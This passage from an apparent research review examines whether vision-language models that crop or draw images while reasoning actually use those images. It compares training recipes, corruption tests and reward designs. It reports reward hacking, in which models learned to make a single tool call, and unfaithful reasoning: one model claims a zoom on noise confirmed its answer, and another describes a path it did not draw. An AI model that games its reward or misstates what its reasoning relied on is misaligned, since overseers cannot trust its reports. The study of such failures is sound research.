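Only Zhao and colleagues altered the images in both versions. But the bonus they removed doesn't depend on what the crop shows, and they tested what the model reports about a crop, not whether it uses the crop to answer.

### Whether the outcome reward did the damage

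Liu and colleagues raised sufficiency from 29% to 76% by adding a reward for it. This gain doesn't show that the outcome reward had been making the crops bad, because the new reward also gives the model being trained information it never had before. A 72-billion-parameter model tries to answer from the crops in each rollout, and the reward reflects whether it succeeds. That feedback should help the trained model choose better crops whether they were bad because of the outcome reward, a poor warm start, easy training questions or weak vision.

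Changes unrelated to the reward also help, such as the feedback on crops in *FaithEyes*, Lv and colleagues' adjustments to attention, and Zhao and colleagues' warm start. An improvement from changing the reward therefore doesn't by itself show that the reward caused the unfaithful reasoning.

Outcome rewards might fail to teach the model to use its crops, or they might train it to stop using them. The formula implies the first when crops don't affect accuracy, because the reward is then the same whether or not the model uses them. Adding a reward for good crops would encourage their use in the first case and counteract the discouragement in the second, so both accounts predict the improvement that Liu and colleagues found.

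Showing whether the outcome reward harms faithfulness or has no effect on it requires a measurement before and after training with that reward alone. Liu and colleagues describe a severe collapse in sufficiency under the curiosity bonus, which sounds like harm, but their tables give no score for the warm-started model before reinforcement learning. We therefore can't tell whether the 29% score under the outcome and format rewards was a fall, a rise or no change. Outcome rewards don't always do damage, since the version of Zhao and colleagues' model trained with only those two rewards still reported most of its crops correctly.

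A further control would separate the effect of the new reward's content from the effect of its size. The sufficiency term rewards good crops, but it also raises the average reward for cropping, as a tool-use bonus does. A developer could shuffle the judge's verdicts among the rollouts on each question, so that the average reward for cropping stays the same but the model learns nothing about which crops were good. If sufficiency rose only with the true verdicts, the rise would be due to rewarding good crops in particular. Swapping crops in both models would then show whether their answers had come to depend on the crops. The experiment would need only modest compute, since Liu and colleagues trained their model in 80 rounds on 16 graphics processors.

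## Whether training recipes predict which models ignore their images

Without that experiment, the closest substitute is comparing released models, whose developers used quite different rewards. If one kind of reward makes models ignore their crops, swapping the crops should change the accuracy of models trained with it the least. In Wang and colleagues' audit, random crops hardly affected DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and Thyme on V* Bench, while Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL lost most of their accuracy.

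### The five recipes

Zheng and colleagues trained DeepEyes on questions about small objects, questions about charts and harder reasoning problems. They had the starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, attempt the questions, and removed those it always got right or always got wrong. They then removed the small-object questions that could not be solved with the correct region of the image. The starting model probably made its attempts without a tool. If so, it had answered every remaining question correctly at least once from the whole image, and no training question would have required a crop, except any it had guessed by luck.

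Pixel Reasoner was trained with a warm start that included self-correction. Its reward included a curiosity bonus, which stopped once enough rollouts zoomed, and a deduction for every visual operation after the first.

*Thyme* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger warm start of about 500,000 examples. Many teach the model to write code that crops a picture, rotates it or increases its contrast, but 100,000 teach it to answer simple questions directly. This may be why Thyme uses its tool on only about one V* question in ten. For reinforcement learning, the team combined public questions with 10,000 difficult high-resolution pictures they collected and annotated by hand.

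Lai, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Mini-o3 from the same starting model as DeepEyes. They wrote six example traces by hand, showing habits such as trial and error, and had an existing vision-language model imitate them on new questions. For the warm start, they kept about 6,000 imitations that ended in a correct answer. Reinforcement learning then rewarded answers that another language model judged correct. Their account of the training mentions neither a format reward nor a tool-use bonus.

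Lai and colleagues also changed how GRPO treats rollouts that reach the limit of six turns without an answer. Such a rollout would normally get a reward of 0, like a wrong answer. If eight of 16 rollouts are correct, four are wrong and four reach the limit, standard GRPO gives the correct ones an advantage of +1 and the other eight an advantage of −1. They set the advantage of the four unfinished rollouts to 0 so that training would not push the model to answer early.

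The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a more elaborate recipe. The team first taught an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, to zoom, using about 10,000 simple examples and then reinforcement learning. They used that model to generate about 120,000 longer traces for Qwen3-VL's warm start. In reinforcement learning they rewarded three things:

- a correct answer;
- correct interpretation of what the tool returned, with coherent reasoning from it to the answer, as judged by Qwen2.5-VL-72B;
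- a number of calls close to a target that Qwen2.5-VL-72B had set in advance, based on how complex the task was.

The description of this stage doesn't specify the reward weights, a limit on calls, or whether every size of Qwen3-VL went through it.

The last column of the table gives the change in accuracy on V* Bench, in percentage points, when Wang and colleagues replaced every crop with a random one:

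| Model | Starting model | Warm start | Reward | Questions | Calls in training | Random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | Outcome, format, bonus for zooming and answering correctly | Small objects, charts, reasoning | Up to 6 | +0.5 |
| Pixel Reasoner | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Yes, with self-correction | Outcome, curiosity bonus | Many high-resolution pictures | 0.05 deducted for each after the first | −2.1 |
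| Thyme | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | About 500,000 examples | Not compared | Public questions, 10,000 annotated pictures | Not compared | −1.0 |
| Mini-o3 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | About 6,000 traces | Outcome | Hard visual search, some of DeepEyes's questions | Up to 6 turns, including the answer | −64.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | About 120,000 traces | Outcome, use of tool feedback, number of calls | Not itemised | Limit undisclosed | −60.7 |

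Because Thyme so rarely zooms, its result can't count for or against any reward, and the table leaves its reward and call limit out.

### If an outcome reward were enough

If an outcome reward were enough to make a model ignore its images, Mini-o3 should behave like DeepEyes. The two models share a starting point and some training questions, and were allowed about the same number of calls in training. The first version of Lai and colleagues' paper (2025) lists 8,000 questions from DeepEyes's set and 4,000 from VisualProbe, their own set of hard search questions. The 2026 version lists 4,000 from each.

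But the models behave very differently. On V* Bench, 45.0% of Mini-o3's rollouts were calibrated, meaning a crop helped and the model stopped calling the tool in time, compared with 7.9% of DeepEyes's. This is a good counterexample to the claim that an outcome reward is sufficient, if the published account of Mini-o3's reward is complete.

Part of the gap comes from how Wang and colleagues define the groups. A rollout can count as calibrated if *any* of its crops has a visual evidence gain of at least 0.01, and Mini-o3 makes about two calls per question to DeepEyes's one. For DeepEyes, at most 19% of crops had an effect that large in either direction. Two independent crops at that rate would give at least one such effect in

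$$1 - 0.81^2 = 0.34$$

or 34% of rollouts. Some of those effects would be harmful, so the extra calls alone can't account for 45.0%.

The comparison also complicates the RL-trap hypothesis that outcome-only reinforcement learning is to blame. Mini-o3's training was closer to outcome-only than that of DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner or Qwen3-VL, yet Mini-o3 had the largest share of calibrated rollouts of the four models that Wang and colleagues sorted into groups.

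A weaker version of the outcome-reward view is still plausible. If outcome rewards favour crops only where cropping raises accuracy, a model trained on hard search questions should use its crops more, as Mini-o3 does.

### If the tool-use bonus were decisive

A tool-use bonus can't be the only reason models ignore their images, because Mini-o3 was trained without one and still has the problem. Wang and colleagues classified 34.6% of its rollouts as "calling without looking", though that figure is an upper bound. The rate was much higher, at 72.8%, for DeepEyes, which was trained with a bonus, so the bonus may still make the problem worse.

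Qwen3-VL is limited evidence against the opposite prediction, that rewarding a model for making tool calls leads it to ignore what they return. Its reward for the number of calls does not depend on what the images show, yet random crops cut its accuracy by two thirds. But the recipe also rewarded correct interpretation of the tool's output, which may have offset any harm from rewarding calls. The result therefore contradicts only the claim that rewarding calls makes a model ignore its images regardless of what else is rewarded.

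The Qwen team added the reward for the number of calls because, in early experiments, their models learned to make a single call whatever the task required. The team describes this as hacking the other two rewards. So a judge that checked how the model interpreted its images was not enough to keep the model searching for longer. DeepEyes also ended up making one call, and its bonus gives no extra credit for a second.

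Rewarding a target number of calls could also encourage unnecessary ones. Wang and colleagues labelled 70.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's rollouts "calling without looking", largely because the model's confidence in the answer was already near its maximum before it zoomed. If the targets were too high for easy questions, the reward would have favoured such calls, but the team has not published the targets.

Ma and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL used its crops more sensibly than Qwen2.5-VL after both had trained under the same outcome reward. They attribute the difference to Qwen3-VL's earlier training with the tool. That training probably included a reward for interpreting returned images, so the difference may come partly from that earlier reward.

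### Changing one part of Mini-o3's recipe

Lai and colleagues removed parts of their own recipe one at a time, which is a better test of each part than a comparison between different developers' models. They tested each version on VisualProbe, with pictures limited to one million pixels. The table gives accuracy on the hardest questions and the average number of turns in correct rollouts:

| Version | Accuracy, % | Turns |
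|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 44.4 | 5.5 |
| No hard search questions | 35.8 | 4.8 |
| Unfinished rollouts counted as wrong | 32.2 | 3.0 |
| No warm start | 25.4 | 1.0 |

Each turn ends in a crop or an answer, so an average of 1.0 turns presumably means that the model answered without zooming. The outcome reward alone evidently did not teach it to search. DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner behaved similarly when their developers removed the bonus. *Deep But Reliable* (2025), another paper on models that zoom repeatedly, reports that models without a warm start give short, vague answers after very few turns.

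The hard questions mattered less for the number of turns. Without them, the model still averaged 4.8 turns, so easier training questions alone don't explain why DeepEyes stops after one call. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that leaving out the warm start did far more damage than leaving out their selection of questions. But Lai and colleagues measured only accuracy and turns and did not corrupt the returned images, so their experiments can't show which parts of the recipe made the model use those images.

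Image size can matter as much as the warm start. When Lai and colleagues raised the limit from 2 million to 12 million pixels, the average number of turns across all rollouts fell from 6.5 to 1.0, and accuracy on the hardest questions fell from 48.0% to 36.1%. Larger images fill more of the model's limited input and leave less room for crops. The model therefore stopped searching on questions where searching would have helped, even though the same kind of reward otherwise accompanied long searches.

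This might also affect the comparison with DeepEyes. A typical V* photograph has about 3.6 million pixels. Mini-o3's usual limit is two million, so it receives a shrunken copy, and a crop can restore the lost detail. Qwen2.5-VL's default limit is about 12 million. If DeepEyes keeps that default, it receives the photograph at full size and has less to gain from a crop. The shrinking can't have lowered Mini-o3's accuracy on V* Bench much, though, since its tool-free accuracy there was 82.3%, close to DeepEyes's 83.3%.

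### Why a larger fall is not a measure of faithfulness

Mini-o3 fell 64 points partly because it tends to call the tool until it reaches the limit, and two features of its training make this behavior likely.

Mini-o3's warm start taught it to keep trying after a miss. *HaPRL* (2026) reused Mini-o3's warm-start traces to train another search model. It removed the longest traces, leaving 6,757, then discarded another 700 dominated by repeated long sentences or phrases about recovering from a mistake. It found that such patterns survive the warm start and reappear as loops in the trained model's rollouts. Versions of the model that imitated the traces more closely, as measured by training loss, often repeated crops and got stuck in these loops.

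Lai and colleagues' change to GRPO also removed the penalty for reaching the turn limit. This makes sense in training, because a model stopped after six turns might have found the object on the seventh. But in a test where every crop is wrong, the model has learned no reason to stop searching and answer from the whole picture. DeepEyes had neither the examples of repeated searching nor this exemption, so it was much less likely to get stuck searching.

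How many points a model loses therefore depends heavily on what it does after a miss. A model that read its crops as well as Mini-o3 does, but answered from the full image after one miss, would lose far fewer points.

The test settings also differed, because Wang and colleagues followed each developer's recommended configuration. They ran DeepEyes with no sampling randomness, Mini-o3 at a temperature of 1.0, and Qwen3-VL at 0.7. Mini-o3 also benefited most from the tool on VisualProbe, where it gained 21.3 points after being trained on that benchmark's training questions. That training may have increased its gain, but it isn't necessary for a benefit, since Qwen3-VL-8B gained 11.7 points on the same benchmark.

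### What five models can show

One possible explanation fits all five models. A model may react to a bad crop when its training examples show how to try again and its reward doesn't discourage retrying. DeepEyes had no such examples. Pixel Reasoner had some, but lost reward for every extra operation. Thyme rarely zooms on these questions, so it has few crops to react to. Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL both had examples of longer searches, and neither recipe describes a fixed penalty for each extra call.

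This explanation is plausible, but it mainly explains why models call the tool again, and says less about whether they use the image to answer. It is also an explanation fitted after the results were known, which is easy to do with so few models. Two of the five reacted strongly. If we picked two of the five at random, we would pick exactly that pair one time in ten. With six unrelated features, each shared by a random two of the five models, the chance that at least one would match the pair is

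$$1 - 0.9^6 \approx 0.47$$

The recipes differ in at least six ways, including the starting model, warm start, reward, questions, picture size and treatment of unfinished rollouts. So even a feature that separated the two groups perfectly would be weak evidence of a cause. Mini-o3 alone is strong evidence against the claim that an outcome reward always makes a model ignore its images, but we can't tell from this comparison which part of its recipe prevented that.

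## Models that generate their own images while reasoning

In all the models discussed so far, outside software supplied the images during reasoning. A unified model is a single model that can read and generate both text and images, so it can write part of its reasoning, draw an image itself and continue from both.

*SelfThinker* (2026) summarises several ways that unified models generate images. Chameleon represents images as tokens, like text. BAGEL, the open model used in most of the research below, has separate sets of weights for reading images and for generating them. It generates an image by refining random noise step by step, guided by the question, the original image and the reasoning so far. The finished image then becomes part of the model's input, as a crop does.

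### A drawing adds no outside information

A crop can restore detail that the model did not receive, but a drawing can't. Let $X$ be everything in the model's input, $V$ the drawing and $Y$ the correct answer. The model computes $V$ from $X$ and random noise, so

$$I(Y; V \mid X) = 0$$

Like a written chain of thought, the model's drawing contains no information about the answer beyond what was already in the input. It can therefore help only as working memory, for example by keeping track of a position in a maze, or as extra computation.

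*Can image generation help visual reasoning?* (Yu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared crops of the original image with generated images on 43 V* questions for which Qwen3-VL-8B had requested a crop or a zoom. The model answered 31 correctly with the crops and 22 when a separate image generator drew the requested view. In another of the paper's examples, the generator turned a small blue stool into a large white one.

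### One maze question

In *Bridging Modal Isolation in Interleaved Thinking*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained BAGEL to solve puzzles by alternating text and drawings. They say earlier work such as *Thinking with Generated Images* (Chern, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had shown that this can work on short spatial and physical tasks, and they wanted to know what happens over longer chains.

In one published trace, the model has to count the turns on a route through a maze from row 9, column 2 to row 1, column 7. It first considers going left, reasons that this leads to a dead end, and draws the attempt. After looking at the drawing, it goes back to the start, writes out a route that goes right, corner by corner, and draws that too. It then lists eight corners and answers "8".

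The second drawing may have helped the model count the turns. But the text had already listed every corner, so the model could have reached the same answer without using the drawing.

Another trace went wrong in both directions. The model planned a series of moves, then drew a path that didn't follow them and passed through walls. Its next text step claimed that the path reached the goal without hitting any walls. Li, Zhou and colleagues call this modal isolation, and they define a loss for each direction:

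$$\ell_{\text{text}\to\text{image}} = d(\hat{w}, w^V) \qquad \ell_{\text{image}\to\text{text}} = d(w^V, \tilde{w})$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the maze state specified in the text, $w^V$ is the state in the drawing, $\tilde{w}$ is the state described in the next text step, and $d$ measures how much two states differ. In the failed maze, the model seems to have reported the path specified in its earlier text instead of the one it drew. Similarly, DeepEyes zoomed in on noise and wrote that the zoom confirmed its answer.

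In *UReason*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) also found that drawings do not reliably show what the model's text described. It is often hard to tell which step failed. *MentisOculi* (2026) reports that unified models can often solve a task in text and sometimes draw it correctly, but still fail when they have to combine the two.

### Rewarding the drawings but not the answer

Li, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate copy of BAGEL for each of four puzzles: Sokoban, where a player pushes boxes onto targets; mazes; scenes whose objects change over several steps; and a ball bouncing off walls.

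The first stage was supervised. One drawing in a correct trace was replaced with a wrong one, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote a continuation that identified the mistake and then either carried on or asked for a new drawing. BAGEL trained on the text of these traces but not on the wrong drawings.

The second stage used reinforcement learning on the drawings alone. BAGEL received part of a correct trace, ending in a drawing instruction, and drew 16 versions of the image. A judge model, Qwen3.5-27B, compared each version with the correct image and gave a reward of 1 if both showed the same puzzle state and 0 otherwise. No reward depended on the final answer, because Li, Zhou and colleagues think an outcome reward would also reinforce correct answers reached through false steps.

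Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Model | Sokoban | Maze | Changing scenes | Bouncing ball | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 16.7 | 10.1 | 45.3 | 29.3 | 25.4 |
| After the supervised stage | 43.7 | 67.1 | 87.7 | 70.3 | 67.2 |
| After the rewards for drawings | 50.0 | 70.6 | 90.7 | 72.7 | 71.0 |

More than 90% of the improvement came from the supervised stage. By my calculation, the four tests contain about 355 questions, and the rewards added about 15 correct answers, eight of them in Sokoban.

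Li, Zhou and colleagues conclude that supervising the steps between text and images is both necessary and effective, but their results support only its effectiveness. BAGEL trained on roughly 15,000 traces for each puzzle, so practice on the puzzles may explain much of the gain. They report no version trained only on correct traces and none trained with an outcome reward.

By the judge's scores, the rewards raised the share of drawings that matched the correct image from 64.7% to 70.9%, while the share of text steps that passed fell slightly, from 65.5% to 64.5%. Rewarding the drawings made them more accurate but did not make the model better at reading them.

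### What a gain in accuracy leaves open

Gu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkMorph*, used no reinforcement learning. They trained BAGEL on about 24,000 example traces, in which the drawings mark a region, trace a path through a maze or reassemble a jigsaw. For comparison, they trained one version to reason only in text and another only in images. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Reasoning | Mazes | Jigsaws | V* Bench | ChartQA | MMVP |
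|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 49.17 | 63.50 | 56.02 | 81.66 | 76.33 |
| Images only | 85.50 | 61.25 | 58.63 | 73.08 | 73.00 |
| Interleaved | 86.67 | 73.75 | 63.87 | 79.78 | 82.66 |

Text-only reasoning was 1.88 points better on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, and interleaved reasoning was 6.33 points better on MMVP. Gu and colleagues explain that in a typical chart question, the model had already identified the right countries and values in text, so highlighting them added little. MMVP depends more on visual details, such as which way a duck's beak points.

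This is a plausible account of when drawing helps, but the gain on MMVP doesn't show that the model used its drawings. The two versions were trained on different text. GPT-4.1 wrote the text-only traces by solving each question, while the interleaved traces followed a separate design for each task. Learning to draw a box around the right object may also improve how a model processes the original picture, even if it doesn't use the box. As with crops, we have to change or hide the drawing to find out whether it affects the answer.

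### Hiding the drawing

In *How and What to Imagine?*, Yang, Sikarwar and colleagues (2026) gave BAGEL two overlapping photographs of a scene and a question that required combining them, such as how many chairs there were in total. They trained it on about 8,000 examples, without any reward, to draw a panorama of the scene before answering. At test time, they let the model finish its panorama, then blocked it from using the panorama to answer. The photographs and the question stayed visible.

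Hiding the panorama barely changed accuracy. Yet the version trained to draw averaged 37.6% on five benchmarks of real scenes, compared with 35.1% for a version trained on the same questions to answer directly. So training a model to draw can apparently raise its accuracy even if it hardly uses the drawings. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the confidence intervals for the two averages overlap and the hiding test covered only four of the five benchmarks. On one of those four, MMSI, the drawing version scored lower than the direct one, so there was no gain that hiding the panorama could have removed.

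The researchers then trained a version that had to use its panorama. Their method, View Dropout, hid half of one photograph when the model answered but not when it drew the panorama, so the model could get the missing part only through the panorama. Average accuracy rose to 40.0%, and hiding the panorama at test time lowered accuracy more than before on three of the four benchmarks.

Hiding the panorama lowered the score by 10.1 points on the MMSI questions that require comparing the two views (p = 0.025). But these questions are one of six categories, and if hiding the panorama had no effect in any of them, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about $1 - 0.975^6 = 0.14$.

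Attention would have been a poor measure of how much the model used the panorama. The panorama received 63.6% of the answer's attention to images in the version that hardly used it and 65.2% in the version trained with View Dropout.

### When drawings do change the answer

Models don't always ignore the images they draw. Yu, Jing and colleagues prompted models to draw a helpful image, without training them to do so, and told them to use evidence from every image. Two unified models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro, each became less accurate on eight of ten tasks.

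In a controlled test, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote the hint and a separate generator drew the image. On V* Bench, the model scored 60.2% with the hint alone and 49.7% with the hint and the drawing. Adding the drawing turned 28 right answers into wrong ones and eight wrong answers into right ones, so it clearly influenced the model.

The same control casts doubt on one of the few apparent successes. On questions about whether an object would fit in a given place, this pairing scored 8.9 points higher with a drawing than when it answered directly, but only 1.9 points higher than with the same hint and no drawing (interval −5.7 to +8.6). Most of the benefit may have come from writing the hint.

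A small change in overall accuracy can also hide an effect on many individual answers. In *See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026), four models, including o3, requested edits such as auxiliary lines and highlights, and an outside program drew them. Replacing these edits with wrong ones lowered overall accuracy by only 0.9 to 4.5 points but changed between 33% and 54% of the answers, though some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Accuracy fell much more in three-dimensional scenes, where o3 dropped from 67.5% to 48.0%.

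Corruption tests are harder to interpret for drawings than for crops. A crop of the wrong region still shows that region accurately, but a drawn path may go through a wall, in which case the model should disregard it. Li, Zhou and colleagues taught BAGEL to do this with some examples in which the reasoning continues from what the drawing should have shown. A model that did so reliably would lose little accuracy when experimenters corrupted its drawings, even if it took every drawing into account.

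### When the drawings are the answer

In *Visual Planning*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by leaving out text. Their model learned only from images and video. Given a picture of a maze, it draws the maze after one move, then after the next, until it reaches the goal. These drawings are the answer, so the model can't ignore them and still answer correctly.

One model that plans by drawing each step was trained with GRPO, with a reward for every step. A program compares each drawing with the one before to work out the move. A move towards the goal earns 1, a legal move that gets no closer earns 0, and an illegal move, such as going through a wall, earns −5. Averaged over three navigation games, 80.6% of the model's plans matched a shortest route, compared with 56.1% for the same model trained to imitate correct plans.

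The warm start used random walks instead of correct plans, because a model that had imitated correct plans drew nearly the same next step every time. All its attempts therefore earned the same reward, which gave GRPO no training signal.

Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write its plans as text, and it scored 53.6%. Reinforcement learning did not help this model. On FrozenLake, one of the three games, its score fell from 68.6% to 54.4% under the same kind of reward. The study is good evidence that GRPO can improve drawings when the reward checks what each one shows. It doesn't establish that drawing is the better way to plan, because the text and image models started from different base models.

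### Which reward explanations carry over

An outcome reward gives a correct answer the same reward whether or not the model used its own drawing, so it should favour using drawings only where that raises accuracy. BAGEL's score on V* Bench fell from 67.0% to 47.6% when it had to draw before answering. If it lost those points by relying on bad drawings, an outcome reward would at first teach it to ignore them.

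Unlike a crop, a drawing is the model's own output, so reinforcement learning can change how the model draws. If developers applied an outcome reward to drawings, it would reward an impossible path that was followed by a correct answer, and the drawings could get worse.

The studies above test neither prediction. ThinkMorph and the panorama models were trained without reinforcement learning. Li, Zhou and colleagues rewarded only the match with a correct image, and Xu and colleagues rewarded each move. None of the studies used a bonus for drawing or a format reward that required a drawing, so they don't test the argument from presence either.

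The panorama experiment shows that a model can learn, without any reward, to make images it hardly uses. Supervised training scored the panorama and the answer separately, and nothing in it required the answer to depend on the panorama. This weakens the case that reinforcement learning is the root cause of the problem, at least for images the model generates itself.

Rewards can be more detailed. *Bridging Interleaved Multi-Modal Reasoning as a Unified Decision Process* (2026) includes a rubric that a judge uses to score each drawing for accuracy and for how much it contributes to the reasoning. But as with crops, the model may not use a good drawing. To test whether it does, researchers would have to train the same unified model twice, once with an outcome reward and once with a reward for its drawings, and then hide the drawings from both versions.
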